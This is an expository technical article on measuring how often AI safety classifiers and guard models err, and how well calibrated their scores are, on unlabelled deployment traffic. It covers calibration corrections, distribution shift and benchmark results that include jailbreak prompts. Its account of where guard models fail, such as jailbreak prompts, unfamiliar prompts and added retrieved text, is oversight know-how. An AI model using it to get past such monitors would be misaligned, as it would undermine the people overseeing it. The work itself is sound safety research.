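# Estimating the reliability of safety classifiers on unlabelled deployment traffic

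## Safety classifiers, deployment traffic and the error rates to be estimated

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless under a content policy, the written rules of a platform or AI company on what content is allowed. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Developers measure a classifier's errors on test sets, which are collections of texts that people have already labelled with the correct answer. The texts a classifier receives once it is in use, its deployment traffic, are unlabelled and seldom closely resemble the test set. The problem is to estimate how often the classifier errs on this traffic and how far to trust the probabilities it assigns to its classifications.

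### From a text to a verdict

Many current classifiers are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to judge content. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two tasks for them. Prompt classification uses only the user's message as input, while response classification also uses the chatbot's reply. Most guard models first classify the text as safe or unsafe, and name a category of harm only if it is unsafe.

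A language model puts out words, so getting a probability of harm from it takes an extra step. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes the step for a guard model of the same name. The input has three parts: an instruction that sets the strictness, a yes/no question (for example, whether the content promotes violence), and the document to be judged. For every word that could come next the model computes a raw number called a logit. The developers keep only the logits of "yes" and "no", here z_yes and z_no, and turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

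score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is 2.6, the score is 0.20. A threshold converts the score into a verdict. This document passes at Shieldstral's default threshold of 0.5, but the classifier would flag it at a threshold of 0.15. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, and some of them fall on harmless texts.

Policies usually cover several harms, so the scores for the different harms have to be combined. In one test, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Shieldstral to the policy of the social network Bluesky by asking the model ten questions about each post, one for each harm label. A post passed if all ten scores were below 0.5 and otherwise took the label with the highest score. Each question adds a chance of a false alarm. If ten questions each wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless posts, and their errors are independent, the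 combined system wrongly flags about 2% of them.

A flag may lead to a block, a human review or a warning. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that hand a flagged request to a different model, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. At launch, Anthropic drew the boundary very wide, so that the classifier also blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were almost certainly benign. Anthropic did this because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic, while a false alarm would only be frustrating. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related hand-overs in testing. A fall in the number of flags does not measure how much harmful material gets through.

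### Why live traffic carries no labels

The most obvious obstacle to estimating error rates is the volume of traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025. A reviewer who judged one message every 30 seconds would get through 960 in eight hours, so labelling a single day's messages would take about 2.7 million reviewers. Random sampling reduces the work, but rare harms still require large samples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 200,000 randomly sampled messages to find 100 with such indicators.

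Privacy rules restrict who may read deployment conversations. Chatterji and colleagues never saw a user's message when they produced the ChatGPT count; language models sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers worked with the results. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, built for Anthropic, that summarises patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading the raw text. Such rules also limit which conversations can be studied. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. The resulting sample is sensible for a study of ordinary use but less suitable for a study of safety errors, since banned accounts presumably hold a disproportionate share of the harmful traffic.

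Labelled examples are also slow and expensive to gather in sufficient numbers, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* gives as a drawback of conventional classifiers. Even experts disagree about some cases. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable. If experts disagree on about a quarter of the items, a classifier's measured accuracy depends partly on whose labels are used.

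Even where good labels exist, they come late, and the traffic may have changed by the time an audit is complete. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) assume that a person or a language-model judge can supply the correct label offline, but not for each item as it passes through a live system. A language-model judge is faster than a person, but it is also a classifier and makes errors of its own. The judge that Sandoval and Topcu used agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.77 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

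### The error rates, on 100,000 items

Suppose 100,000 items pass through a classifier in a day, and 1% of them are harmful. This share is the *prevalence*. The classifier flags 80% of the harmful items, which is its *recall*, and 2% of the harmless ones, which is its *false-positive rate*. The day then looks like this:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
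| Passed | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Here it is 800 out of 2,780, or 28.8%. About seven in ten flagged items are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 2%, because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Precision is lower still for rarer harms. At a prevalence of 0.05%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would catch 40 harmful items and wrongly flag 1,999, for a precision of about 2%. OpenAI compares its situation to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

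*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 800 plus 97,020 out of 100,000, or 97.8%. A classifier that flags nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99%, because it is right on all 99,000 harmless items. Accuracy gives equal weight to missing a harmful item and flagging a harmless one, so when harm is rare it can favour classifiers that flag very little.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, offers a cost that allows for this. Write π for the prevalence and λ for the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. The expected cost per item is

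cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

where the miss rate is 1 minus recall. In the example the classifier costs 0.0198 + 0.002λ, and the one that flags nothing costs 0.01λ. The two are equal at a λ of about 2.5. Anyone who thinks a missed harmful item more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the classifier with the lower accuracy.

Someone running this classifier without labels sees only the right-hand column of the table, with 2,780 items flagged and 97,220 passed. Reviewers could calculate the precision by checking the flagged items. The 200 misses are harder to find, because they make up only one in 486 of the passed items. The share of traffic blocked doesn't show how many there are either because, as Sandoval and Topcu point out, harmful items that the classifier misses don't add to the block count.

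### Calibration

Recall, precision and the other measures describe a classifier's verdicts, while *calibration* describes the scores behind them. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of harmful items, so that 80% of the items it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibrated scores would be very useful on unlabelled traffic, because their sum over all items would give the expected number of harmful ones, and their sum over the passed items alone would give the expected number of misses.

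"Calibrated" has a second use in this field. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses it for a threshold's false-positive rate and recall, and explicitly separates this from calibration of probabilities. Here the word always refers to the probabilities.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It works with confidence, the probability the classifier gives to its own verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, an item scored 0.9 is a harmful verdict with confidence 0.9, and an item scored 0.1 is a harmless verdict with confidence 0.9 as well. One sorts the items into bins by confidence, compares the mean confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the items. For a test set of 1,000 items and three bins of equal width between 0.5 and 1:

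| Bin | Items | Mean confidence | Verdicts right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 100 | 0.60 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 200 | 0.80 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 700 | 0.98 | 630 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.081, or 8.1%. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so this classifier is overconfident. Filling in the fourth column requires labels, so nobody can compute an ECE directly on unlabelled traffic.

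A classifier can be accurate but badly calibrated. If the classifier in the 100,000-item example, which is right on 97.8% of its verdicts, gave every verdict a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be 37.8%. Liu and colleagues found a similar ECE in a real guard model. On prompts written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9%, even though its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 92.8%.

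A classifier can also be calibrated but useless. A model that gives every item in the example a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 1% of the items are harmful. But it flags nothing and cannot distinguish harmful items from harmless ones. There was a milder case in Hu's comparison of general-purpose language models prompted to moderate about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items.

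When harm is rare, the ECE can be low even if a classifier is poorly calibrated on the items it flags, because the ECE weights each bin by its size and most items are passed. Suppose the classifier in the example attaches a confidence of 0.9 to every flag, when only 28.8% of its flags are right, and is perfectly calibrated on everything it passes. The gap on the flagged items is 61 percentage points, but they make up only 2.8% of the traffic, so the ECE is just 1.7%, even though the confidence scores are far too high on the items where someone has to act. Splitting the ECE by true class exposes part of the problem. In Hu's data, Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of harmless content, had an ECE of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones.

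### Source data, target data and three kinds of shift

*Source data* are the labelled data on which developers trained or tested the classifier. *Target data* are the deployment traffic, normally unlabelled, on which we want to estimate the classifier's reliability. If both came from the same distribution, the test-set figures would also apply to the target data, within sampling error. The distributions are rarely the same, and the ways the test-set figures can be wrong depend on how the distributions differ.

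Under *covariate shift*, the frequency of inputs changes, but the probability of harm given an input does not. For example, a coded phrase for selling drugs may spread beyond the small circle that has long used it. Posts containing the phrase break the policy just as they did before, but they are now more common, and the source data held too few for the classifier to learn from. If 250 of the 1,000 harmful items in the example came to use the phrase and the classifier missed them all, recall would fall from 80% to 60%, even though those items make up only 0.25% of the traffic. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for monitoring toxicity classifiers, is motivated by the concern that coded language and abuse aimed at particular groups may increase while the overall distribution of text changes only modestly.

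Under *label shift* the prevalence changes, but harmful items and harmless items each look as they did before. A wave of abuse after a football match might raise prevalence from 1% to 5% without changing the kinds of insults or their wording. Recall and the false-positive rate stay at 80% and 2%, because each depends on only one class. Precision rises to 67.8%. Even perfectly calibrated scores become miscalibrated. Items scored 0.8 used to be harmful at odds of 4 to 1; the rise in prevalence multiplies those odds by about 5.2, so about 95% of items with that score are now harmful.

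Moving from a test set to live traffic often involves a larger label shift of this kind, though other things may change too. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier in the example would have a precision of 97.6% on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, compared with 28.8% on the traffic.

Under *concept shift*, the probability of harm given an input changes, for instance because the policy changes. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from a Chinese social platform at four levels of risk, first under one policy and then under a revised one. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A classifier that reproduced every old label would be right on 80% of the posts under the new policy, but its scores and confidence would be the same as before. Slang can also cause concept shift, when an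 innocent word takes on a harmful meaning and the same sentence becomes a violation. When only the policy changes, however, the posts are identical before and after, so no one could detect the change from the traffic alone.

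## How well safety classifiers are calibrated, and how their scores are corrected

Most of the safety classifiers that researchers have tested on labelled benchmarks are overconfident. Adjusting the scores with a single number fitted to labelled data can remove most of the calibration error, provided the labels come from the same kind of data as the test. Live traffic has no such labels. Some corrections don't need labels, but they rely on an assumption about the classifier's scores that fails badly when harm is rare.

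### Overconfidence on benchmarks

In the earlier of the two main studies, first posted in October 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. For prompts, the average ECE (the gap between confidence and accuracy) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. For replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. On one large set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%.

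A safety classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on one dataset is a poor guide to its ECE on another. WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts written by hand, but 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Llama Guard showed the opposite pattern, with an ECE of 32.6% on SimpleSafetyTests and 9.0% on the OpenAI dataset.

Hu found similar overconfidence in general-purpose language models used as moderators. The Safety-Flag benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven existing benchmarks, and about half of the items are harmful. The items include harmful replies, jailbreak prompts (written to get around safeguards), harmless prompts that look dangerous, moral judgements and veiled attacks on social groups. Hu gave every model the same items and told it to answer A to flag an item or B to let it pass, then computed a score from the logits of the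 two letters.

Hu found that the six general-purpose models had an average confidence of 94% but an average accuracy of 74%. All six were overconfident, whether they flagged too much, like Llama-3.1-8B, or too little, like OLMo-2-7B. Four dedicated guards were better calibrated on the same items, excluding the moral judgements, which their policies don't cover. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 7.6% for Aegis to 17.8% for ShieldGemma, compared with a mean of 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Part of this advantage arose because two of the guards had trained on data that overlapped with the test. On benchmarks with no documented overlap, the guards' mean ECE was 13%.

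Newer guards are still miscalibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an average ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate guards in their comparison. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, reached 8.8% with a different kind of score. The model hides some of the words in a text and estimates how probable they are, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe, then uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as the logit. LLaDA-Guard was also about as accurate as the best of the other guards.

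### Jailbreak prompts and unfamiliar replies

Guards were much worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts than on the replies to them. Averaging Liu and colleagues' figures for the six guards that can judge both gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 51% on the prompts and 20% on the replies. Llama Guard had the highest ECE on prompts, at 69.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak methods change prompts more than they change replies, which would make the prompts less like the guards' training data.

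Calibration on replies varied with the model that had written them. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on replies by Qwen and 39.4% on replies by Zephyr. Each of these subsets held only 33 to 69 replies, so the individual figures are rough, but the ECE of all nine guards varied widely from one model's replies to another's. Most of the guards had an ECE at or near zero on replies by GPT-4 and Claude 2, because those models clearly refused the requests and a refusal is easy to classify. An operator who replaces the chatbot may therefore change how well its guard is calibrated.

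Some guards also seem to classify the prompt when they should be classifying the reply. Liu and colleagues replaced the replies with a blank space, which is harmless whatever the prompt. Llama Guard's average probability that the blank reply was safe was 62% after a safe prompt but only 29% after an unsafe one. A guard with this flaw will overestimate how likely replies are to be unsafe wherever a chatbot properly refuses many harmful requests.

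### Temperature scaling

The standard correction is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature T. In the notation used earlier for a guard that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about harm:

corrected score = exp(z_yes / T) / (exp(z_yes / T) + exp(z_no / T))

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, divided by the temperature. If z_yes is 4.2 and z_no is −1.8, the gap is 6 and the original score is 0.998. A temperature of 3 reduces the gap to 2 and the score to 0.88, and a temperature of 6 reduces the gap to 1 and the score to 0.73. Temperatures above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them towards 0 or 1.

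Developers choose the T that minimises the average negative log-likelihood on labelled items, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This loss is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. Suppose 100 items all have a logit gap of 6, and reviewers find that 80 are harmful. The average loss is 1.20 without correction and falls to its minimum of 0.50 at a temperature of 4.3, where every score becomes 0.80.

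If the reviewers had found 95 harmful items instead, the best temperature would have been 2.0 and the corrected score 0.95. Temperature scaling needs labels because the classifier's 100 scores are the same in both cases, so a developer couldn't determine from them whether to use 4.3 or 2.0.

Dividing by a positive temperature keeps the scores in the same order and moves none of them across 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5 the classifier therefore gives the same verdicts as before, and its recall, precision and false-positive rate don't change. At any other threshold, verdicts may change unless the operator adjusts the threshold to match. With a temperature of 4.3, an operator who had been flagging items above 0.15 would need to raise the threshold to about 0.40 to flag the same items.

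Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the Safety-Flag items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits:

| Model | Accuracy | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
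| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

The correction fits only a single number, yet it cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It doesn't fix a moderator's poor decisions, though. Llama-3.1-8B still flags 85% of harmless items after the correction, but with less confidence.

The order of the scores matters when an operator sends the least confident verdicts to a human reviewer. When Hu set aside the less confident half of the items, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo-2-7B's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling cannot improve either result, because the same items would go to the reviewer.

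Temperature scaling also cannot separate items that share a score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that writes out its reasoning first. Scaling with a single temperature reduced the label-only guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no range for setting a threshold. With the false-positive rate capped at 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall.

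A temperature fitted under one prompt may not suit the same model under another. When Hu replaced the letters with "flag" and "do not flag", Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on XSTest, one of the seven benchmarks, fell from 97% to 33%. Hu kept the prompt and the letters fixed in the calibration tests, so a developer who changes either would be wise to refit the temperature.

### Corrections that need no labels

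*Contextual calibration* estimates a classifier's bias from an input with no content, such as a blank space or "N/A". The method divides the probability of each class by the probability which that class received on the blank input, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In terms of odds:

corrected odds of harm = original odds × (probability of "safe" on the blank input / probability of "harmful" on the blank input)

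*UniGuard* (2026) describes contextual calibration as a way to detect whether a guard prefers one verdict by default. The method assumes that an unbiased classifier would give a blank input equal probabilities of being safe and harmful, which is questionable for a safety classifier because a blank message is harmless. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, which seems correct. Contextual calibration corrects for this as if it were bias by multiplying the odds of harm by 90, which raises a harm score of 0.10 to 0.91.

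*Batch calibration* replaces the blank input with the average over a batch of unlabelled items from the target data:

corrected odds of harm = original odds × (average probability of "safe" in the batch / average probability of "harmful" in the batch)

This is the only correction described here that uses the deployment traffic itself, which makes it attractive for a classifier in use. It assumes that an unbiased classifier would have an average score of 0.5 over the batch. If the average is lower, the method raises every score. But the average can be low either because the classifier flags too little or because few items in the batch are harmful, and the method cannot distinguish between the two.

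Contextual calibration lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for five of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested, but by less than three percentage points each. It raised WildGuard's average from 14.4% to 24.1%. On replies, it raised the average for seven of nine guards, including MD-Judge, whose average rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. Batch calibration, with each full test set as the batch, raised the average on prompts for all six guards. On replies, it lowered the average slightly for five of the nine.

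The effect of batch calibration varies with the share of harmful items in the test set. It lowered ECE for five of the six guards on the WildGuardMix prompts, of which 44% are harmful. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. Liu and colleagues likewise suspect that differences in the mix of classes explain the poor results.

Another option with a general-purpose model is to ask it how confident it is. Hu had six models rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings had a lower ECE than the confidence computed from the logits (4.0% versus 12.7% for OLMo-2-7B). However, the ratings were worse at giving wrong verdicts lower confidence than correct ones, and Hu tested them only on the same balanced items.

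### Whether a fitted temperature carries over

Hu's temperatures came from the same pool of items as the test, so they don't show what happens on other data. Liu and colleagues tested this by fitting each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones in similar language, and applying it to all the other datasets. The average ECE on prompts barely changed. WildGuard's went from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. The average ECE on replies improved more, falling for eight of nine guards, but by no more than about three and a half points.

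Temperature scaling reduced calibration error considerably more when the labels came from the same source as the test prompts. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 28.6% without correction, 26.0% with the temperature from XSTest, and 19.9% with a temperature fitted to 100 labelled items from WildGuardMix's own training data. For Llama Guard 3, the corresponding figures were 20.5%, 20.4% and 16.4%. An ECE of 16% is still high, and even the better-matched temperature left most of the error uncorrected.

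The dataset in this study that most resembles ordinary chatbot traffic is ToxicChat, which consists of 2,853 real prompts from users of a public chatbot demo. About 12.7% of them are harmful. The ECE of the six guards was as follows:

| Guard | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 11.0% | 11.3% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
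| Llama Guard 2 | 15.9% | 15.8% | 22.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.5% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 20.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 20.5% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 34.6% |
| Aegis Permissive | 8.2% | 14.9% | 9.2% | 27.9% |
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 19.1% | 39.0% | 23.8% |

The borrowed temperature made calibration worse for four guards and hardly better for the other two. Batch calibration made it worse for all six. Contextual calibration worsened calibration most for the three guards that had rated a blank prompt at least 90% safe, because it raised their scores the most. It helped Aegis Defensive, the only guard that had rated the blank prompt as probably harmful, because it lowered that guard's scores, which suits mostly harmless traffic. But someone without labels would not know which of the six results to expect.

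### Traffic with 1% harm

Many harms are much rarer than toxicity is in ToxicChat. In the earlier example, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% ran on 100,000 items, of which 1% were harmful. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it gives one score to every item it flags and another to every item it passes. Calibrated scores would equal the share of harmful items in each group, which is 0.288 for flagged items and 0.002 for passed ones. The average score over all items would then be 0.01, exactly the prevalence, so the scores would need no correction.

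Batch calibration corrects them anyway. It takes the average of 0.01 as a sign of bias and multiplies all odds of harm by 0.99/0.01, or 99:

| | Items | Truly harmful | Calibrated score | Score after batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,780 | 800 | 0.288 | 0.976 |
| Passed | 97,220 | 200 | 0.002 | 0.169 |
| Harmful items implied by the scores | | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 19,200 |

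ECE rises from zero to about 18%, and the scores now imply 19 times too many harmful items. Batch calibration also fails when a classifier's scores start out too high. If the scores averaged 0.10 on this traffic, they should be lowered, but batch calibration would multiply their odds by 9.

The last column also shows what happens when a temperature is fitted on a balanced benchmark. On a test set that is half harmful, 97.6% of the items this classifier flags and 16.9% of the items it passes would be harmful, so scores of 0.976 and 0.169 are perfectly calibrated there. A developer who fitted the temperature well on that benchmark and then used it on live traffic would get the same inflated total of 19,200, even if harmful and harmless items each looked just as they did in the benchmark.

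No other temperature would repair the scores either, because the flagged items' scores need to fall from 0.976 to 0.288 and a temperature can't move a score across 0.5. A change in prevalence adds the same constant to every logit gap, here about −4.6, whereas a temperature can only multiply the gap. If only prevalence has changed, adding the constant restores calibration, but calculating it requires an estimate of the live prevalence. The same applies to LLaDA-Guard's scores, which Lek and colleagues convert into probabilities by assuming that half of all texts are unsafe.

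### From familiar benchmarks to new prompts

Live traffic also differs from benchmarks in its content. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Among the guards with separate results for the two sets, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest fall, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

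The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains little of Qwen3Guard's fall in accuracy. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful, while the public set included several hundred harmless ones. But recall on the harmful prompts alone also fell. Young's totals imply a recall of about 90% on the public set. On the new prompts, an accuracy of 33.8% means 49 correct verdicts, at most 10 of them on harmless prompts, so the guard caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%.

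The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for the new prompts and acknowledges that they may favour the kinds of attack expected to succeed. The counts of harmless prompts in the dataset description add up to 610, but the stated total is 510. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training, but could not confirm it. The new prompts may also have been harder for any guard because they used professional or research settings to disguise their purpose.

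*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) also found low accuracy in a test with more data, which ran three guards on 13 public datasets. Average accuracy across the datasets was 58% for Granite Guardian 3.1 2B, 68% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. Several of the datasets contain instructions hidden in documents or attempts to extract secrets, so the test covered more than ordinary content moderation.

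Faulkner and colleagues also trained second models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right, using 12 datasets for training and the 13th for testing. This imitates the position of an operator whose traffic nobody is allowed to read. Some of these models could tell right verdicts from wrong ones on the unseen dataset even when their probabilities had become less well calibrated. The benefit varied widely between guards and datasets, and the researchers name calibration that transfers to new data as one of the main unsolved problems.

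Text added to a prompt can also change a guard's verdict. Many chatbots retrieve documents and add them to the user's message before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added such documents to the input of several guards and found that this changed 10.9% of verdicts on prompts on average, and from 3% to 24% depending on the guard. Most of the changes were from right to wrong. A benchmark of bare prompts would not reveal these errors.

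Young did not measure confidence, but accuracy alone limits how far temperature scaling could lower the ECE. With a threshold of 0.5, the confidence of a yes-or-no verdict is never below 50%, so a guard that is right on 33.8% of its verdicts has an ECE of at least 16% at any temperature. If its average confidence stayed at 90%, the ECE would be at least 56%.

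## What unlabelled traffic can and cannot reveal

Batch calibration goes wrong on live traffic because it relies on a guess about the prevalence of harm, which nobody has measured there. No method can recover a classifier's error rates from unlabelled items, however many there are, without an assumption about how the labels in the target data relate to those in the source data.

### Where the information is missing

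Write x for a text and y for its true label, harmful or harmless. The argument has three premises.

1. Unlabelled traffic shows how often each kind of text occurs, which is the distribution p_t(x), with t for target. The classifier computes its score from the text alone, so p_t(x) also fixes the distribution of scores and the share of items flagged.
2. Error rates depend on something else as well, the probability p_t(y | x) that a text in the traffic has a given label. The overall error rate is the average, over all texts in the traffic, of the probability that the true label differs from the classifier's verdict.
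3. Labelled source data show p_s(y | x), the same probability in the source data. Nothing in either dataset forces the two probabilities to be equal.

Many different labellings of the traffic fit everything the operator has observed, and they imply different error rates. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. A classifier's error rates on unlabelled traffic are not identified, so collecting more unlabelled traffic would not determine them.

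### Two cases with the same traffic

Take the earlier classifier, which flags 2,780 of 100,000 items and passes 97,220. As before, it gives every flagged item a score of 0.288 and every passed item a score of 0.002. Here are two ways the true labels could fall:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items among the 2,780 flagged | 800 | 1,800 |
| Harmful items among the 97,220 passed | 200 | 3,200 |
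| Prevalence | 1% | 5% |
| Recall | 80% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 1.03% |
| Precision | 28.8% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.8% | 95.8% |
| ECE | 0% | 4% |

The texts, scores and verdicts are the same in both cases. The first case could become the second if 4,000 posts used an expression that had recently taken on a harmful meaning, and the classifier happened to flag 1,000 of them for other reasons. The classifier would then miss 16 times as many harmful items, although its precision and false-positive rate would both be better. The scores add up to about 1,000 harmful items in both cases, which is correct for the first but only a fifth of the true number for the second.

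More traffic makes the estimated flag rate more precise. Its standard error is about 0.05 percentage points with 100,000 randomly sampled items and about 0.005 with 10 million. But the two cases being compared would both produce a flag rate of 2.78%, so the extra precision can't distinguish them.

Someone who knew the new expression could tell the cases apart by reading the texts, but that would mean labelling them. A second model used as a judge would also have unknown error rates on this traffic.

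### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this argument. They give the estimator more than any operator has: the complete source distribution of texts and labels, p_s(x, y), and the complete distribution of target texts, p_t(x), both without sampling error. Their proposition is that, absent further assumptions,

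target accuracy is identified ⇔ p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) leave exactly one possible p_t(y | x)

If only one p_t(y | x) is possible, anyone can use it to calculate the accuracy of any classifier. To show the converse, suppose that two candidates remain and disagree about some texts. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that, on each of those texts, gives the verdict that is less likely to be right under the first candidate than under the second. Its overall error rate is therefore higher under the first candidate, because the differences on individual texts can't cancel out, and the data can't show which rate is true.

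For a particular classifier, the differences might cancel, leaving its accuracy the same under both candidates. That would be of little help to a safety team, which could know the accuracy and still not know the recall. In the first case above, the classifier makes 2,180 errors. Other labellings of the same traffic give the same number of errors, with recall ranging from 56% to 100%.

Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with covariate shift and label shift, and the running example can illustrate it too. Suppose the source data is a balanced test set on which the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. For simplicity, suppose also that there are only two kinds of text, those the classifier flags and those it passes. On live traffic, it flags 2.78% of texts. An analyst who assumes label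 shift keeps the recall and false-positive rate from the test set and solves for the prevalence. One who assumes covariate shift keeps the share of harmful items within each kind of text, which in the test set was 97.6% for flagged texts and 16.9% for passed ones.

| Assumption | Harmful and flagged | Harmful and passed | Recall | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 800 | 200 | 80% | 2.2% |
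| Covariate shift | about 2,710 | about 16,480 | 14% | 16.5% |

Both analysts calculate correctly from the same data. Anyone who rejects a prevalence of 19% because it seems absurd for most platforms is using knowledge about prevalence that did not come from the traffic.

In Garg and colleagues' example, where the texts of each class follow a bell curve, the two assumptions give the same error rate if the source data is balanced and the classifier's threshold is exactly midway between the two curves. Because of a sign error in the last step of their derivation, Garg and colleagues make the slightly too strong claim that the error rates differ for every classifier. Their corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

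### Letting the classifier say it is unsure

Instead of an exact error rate, an operator might ask only that the classifier indicate when a label is uncertain. A *prediction set* does this by including every label that remains plausible. For a safety classifier, the set can be "harmful", "harmless" or both, and an operator could send the items with both labels to a reviewer. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether source labels and unlabelled target data are enough to build such sets. It requires the sets to cover each class separately. At a level of 90%, at least 90% of truly harmful items must have "harmful" in their set, and the same must hold for harmless items and the "harmless" label.

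A rule can meet this coverage requirement without any target labels by returning both labels for every item, but such sets are useless. Han and colleagues prove that any rule that meets the requirement without target labels must return needlessly large sets on some traffic.

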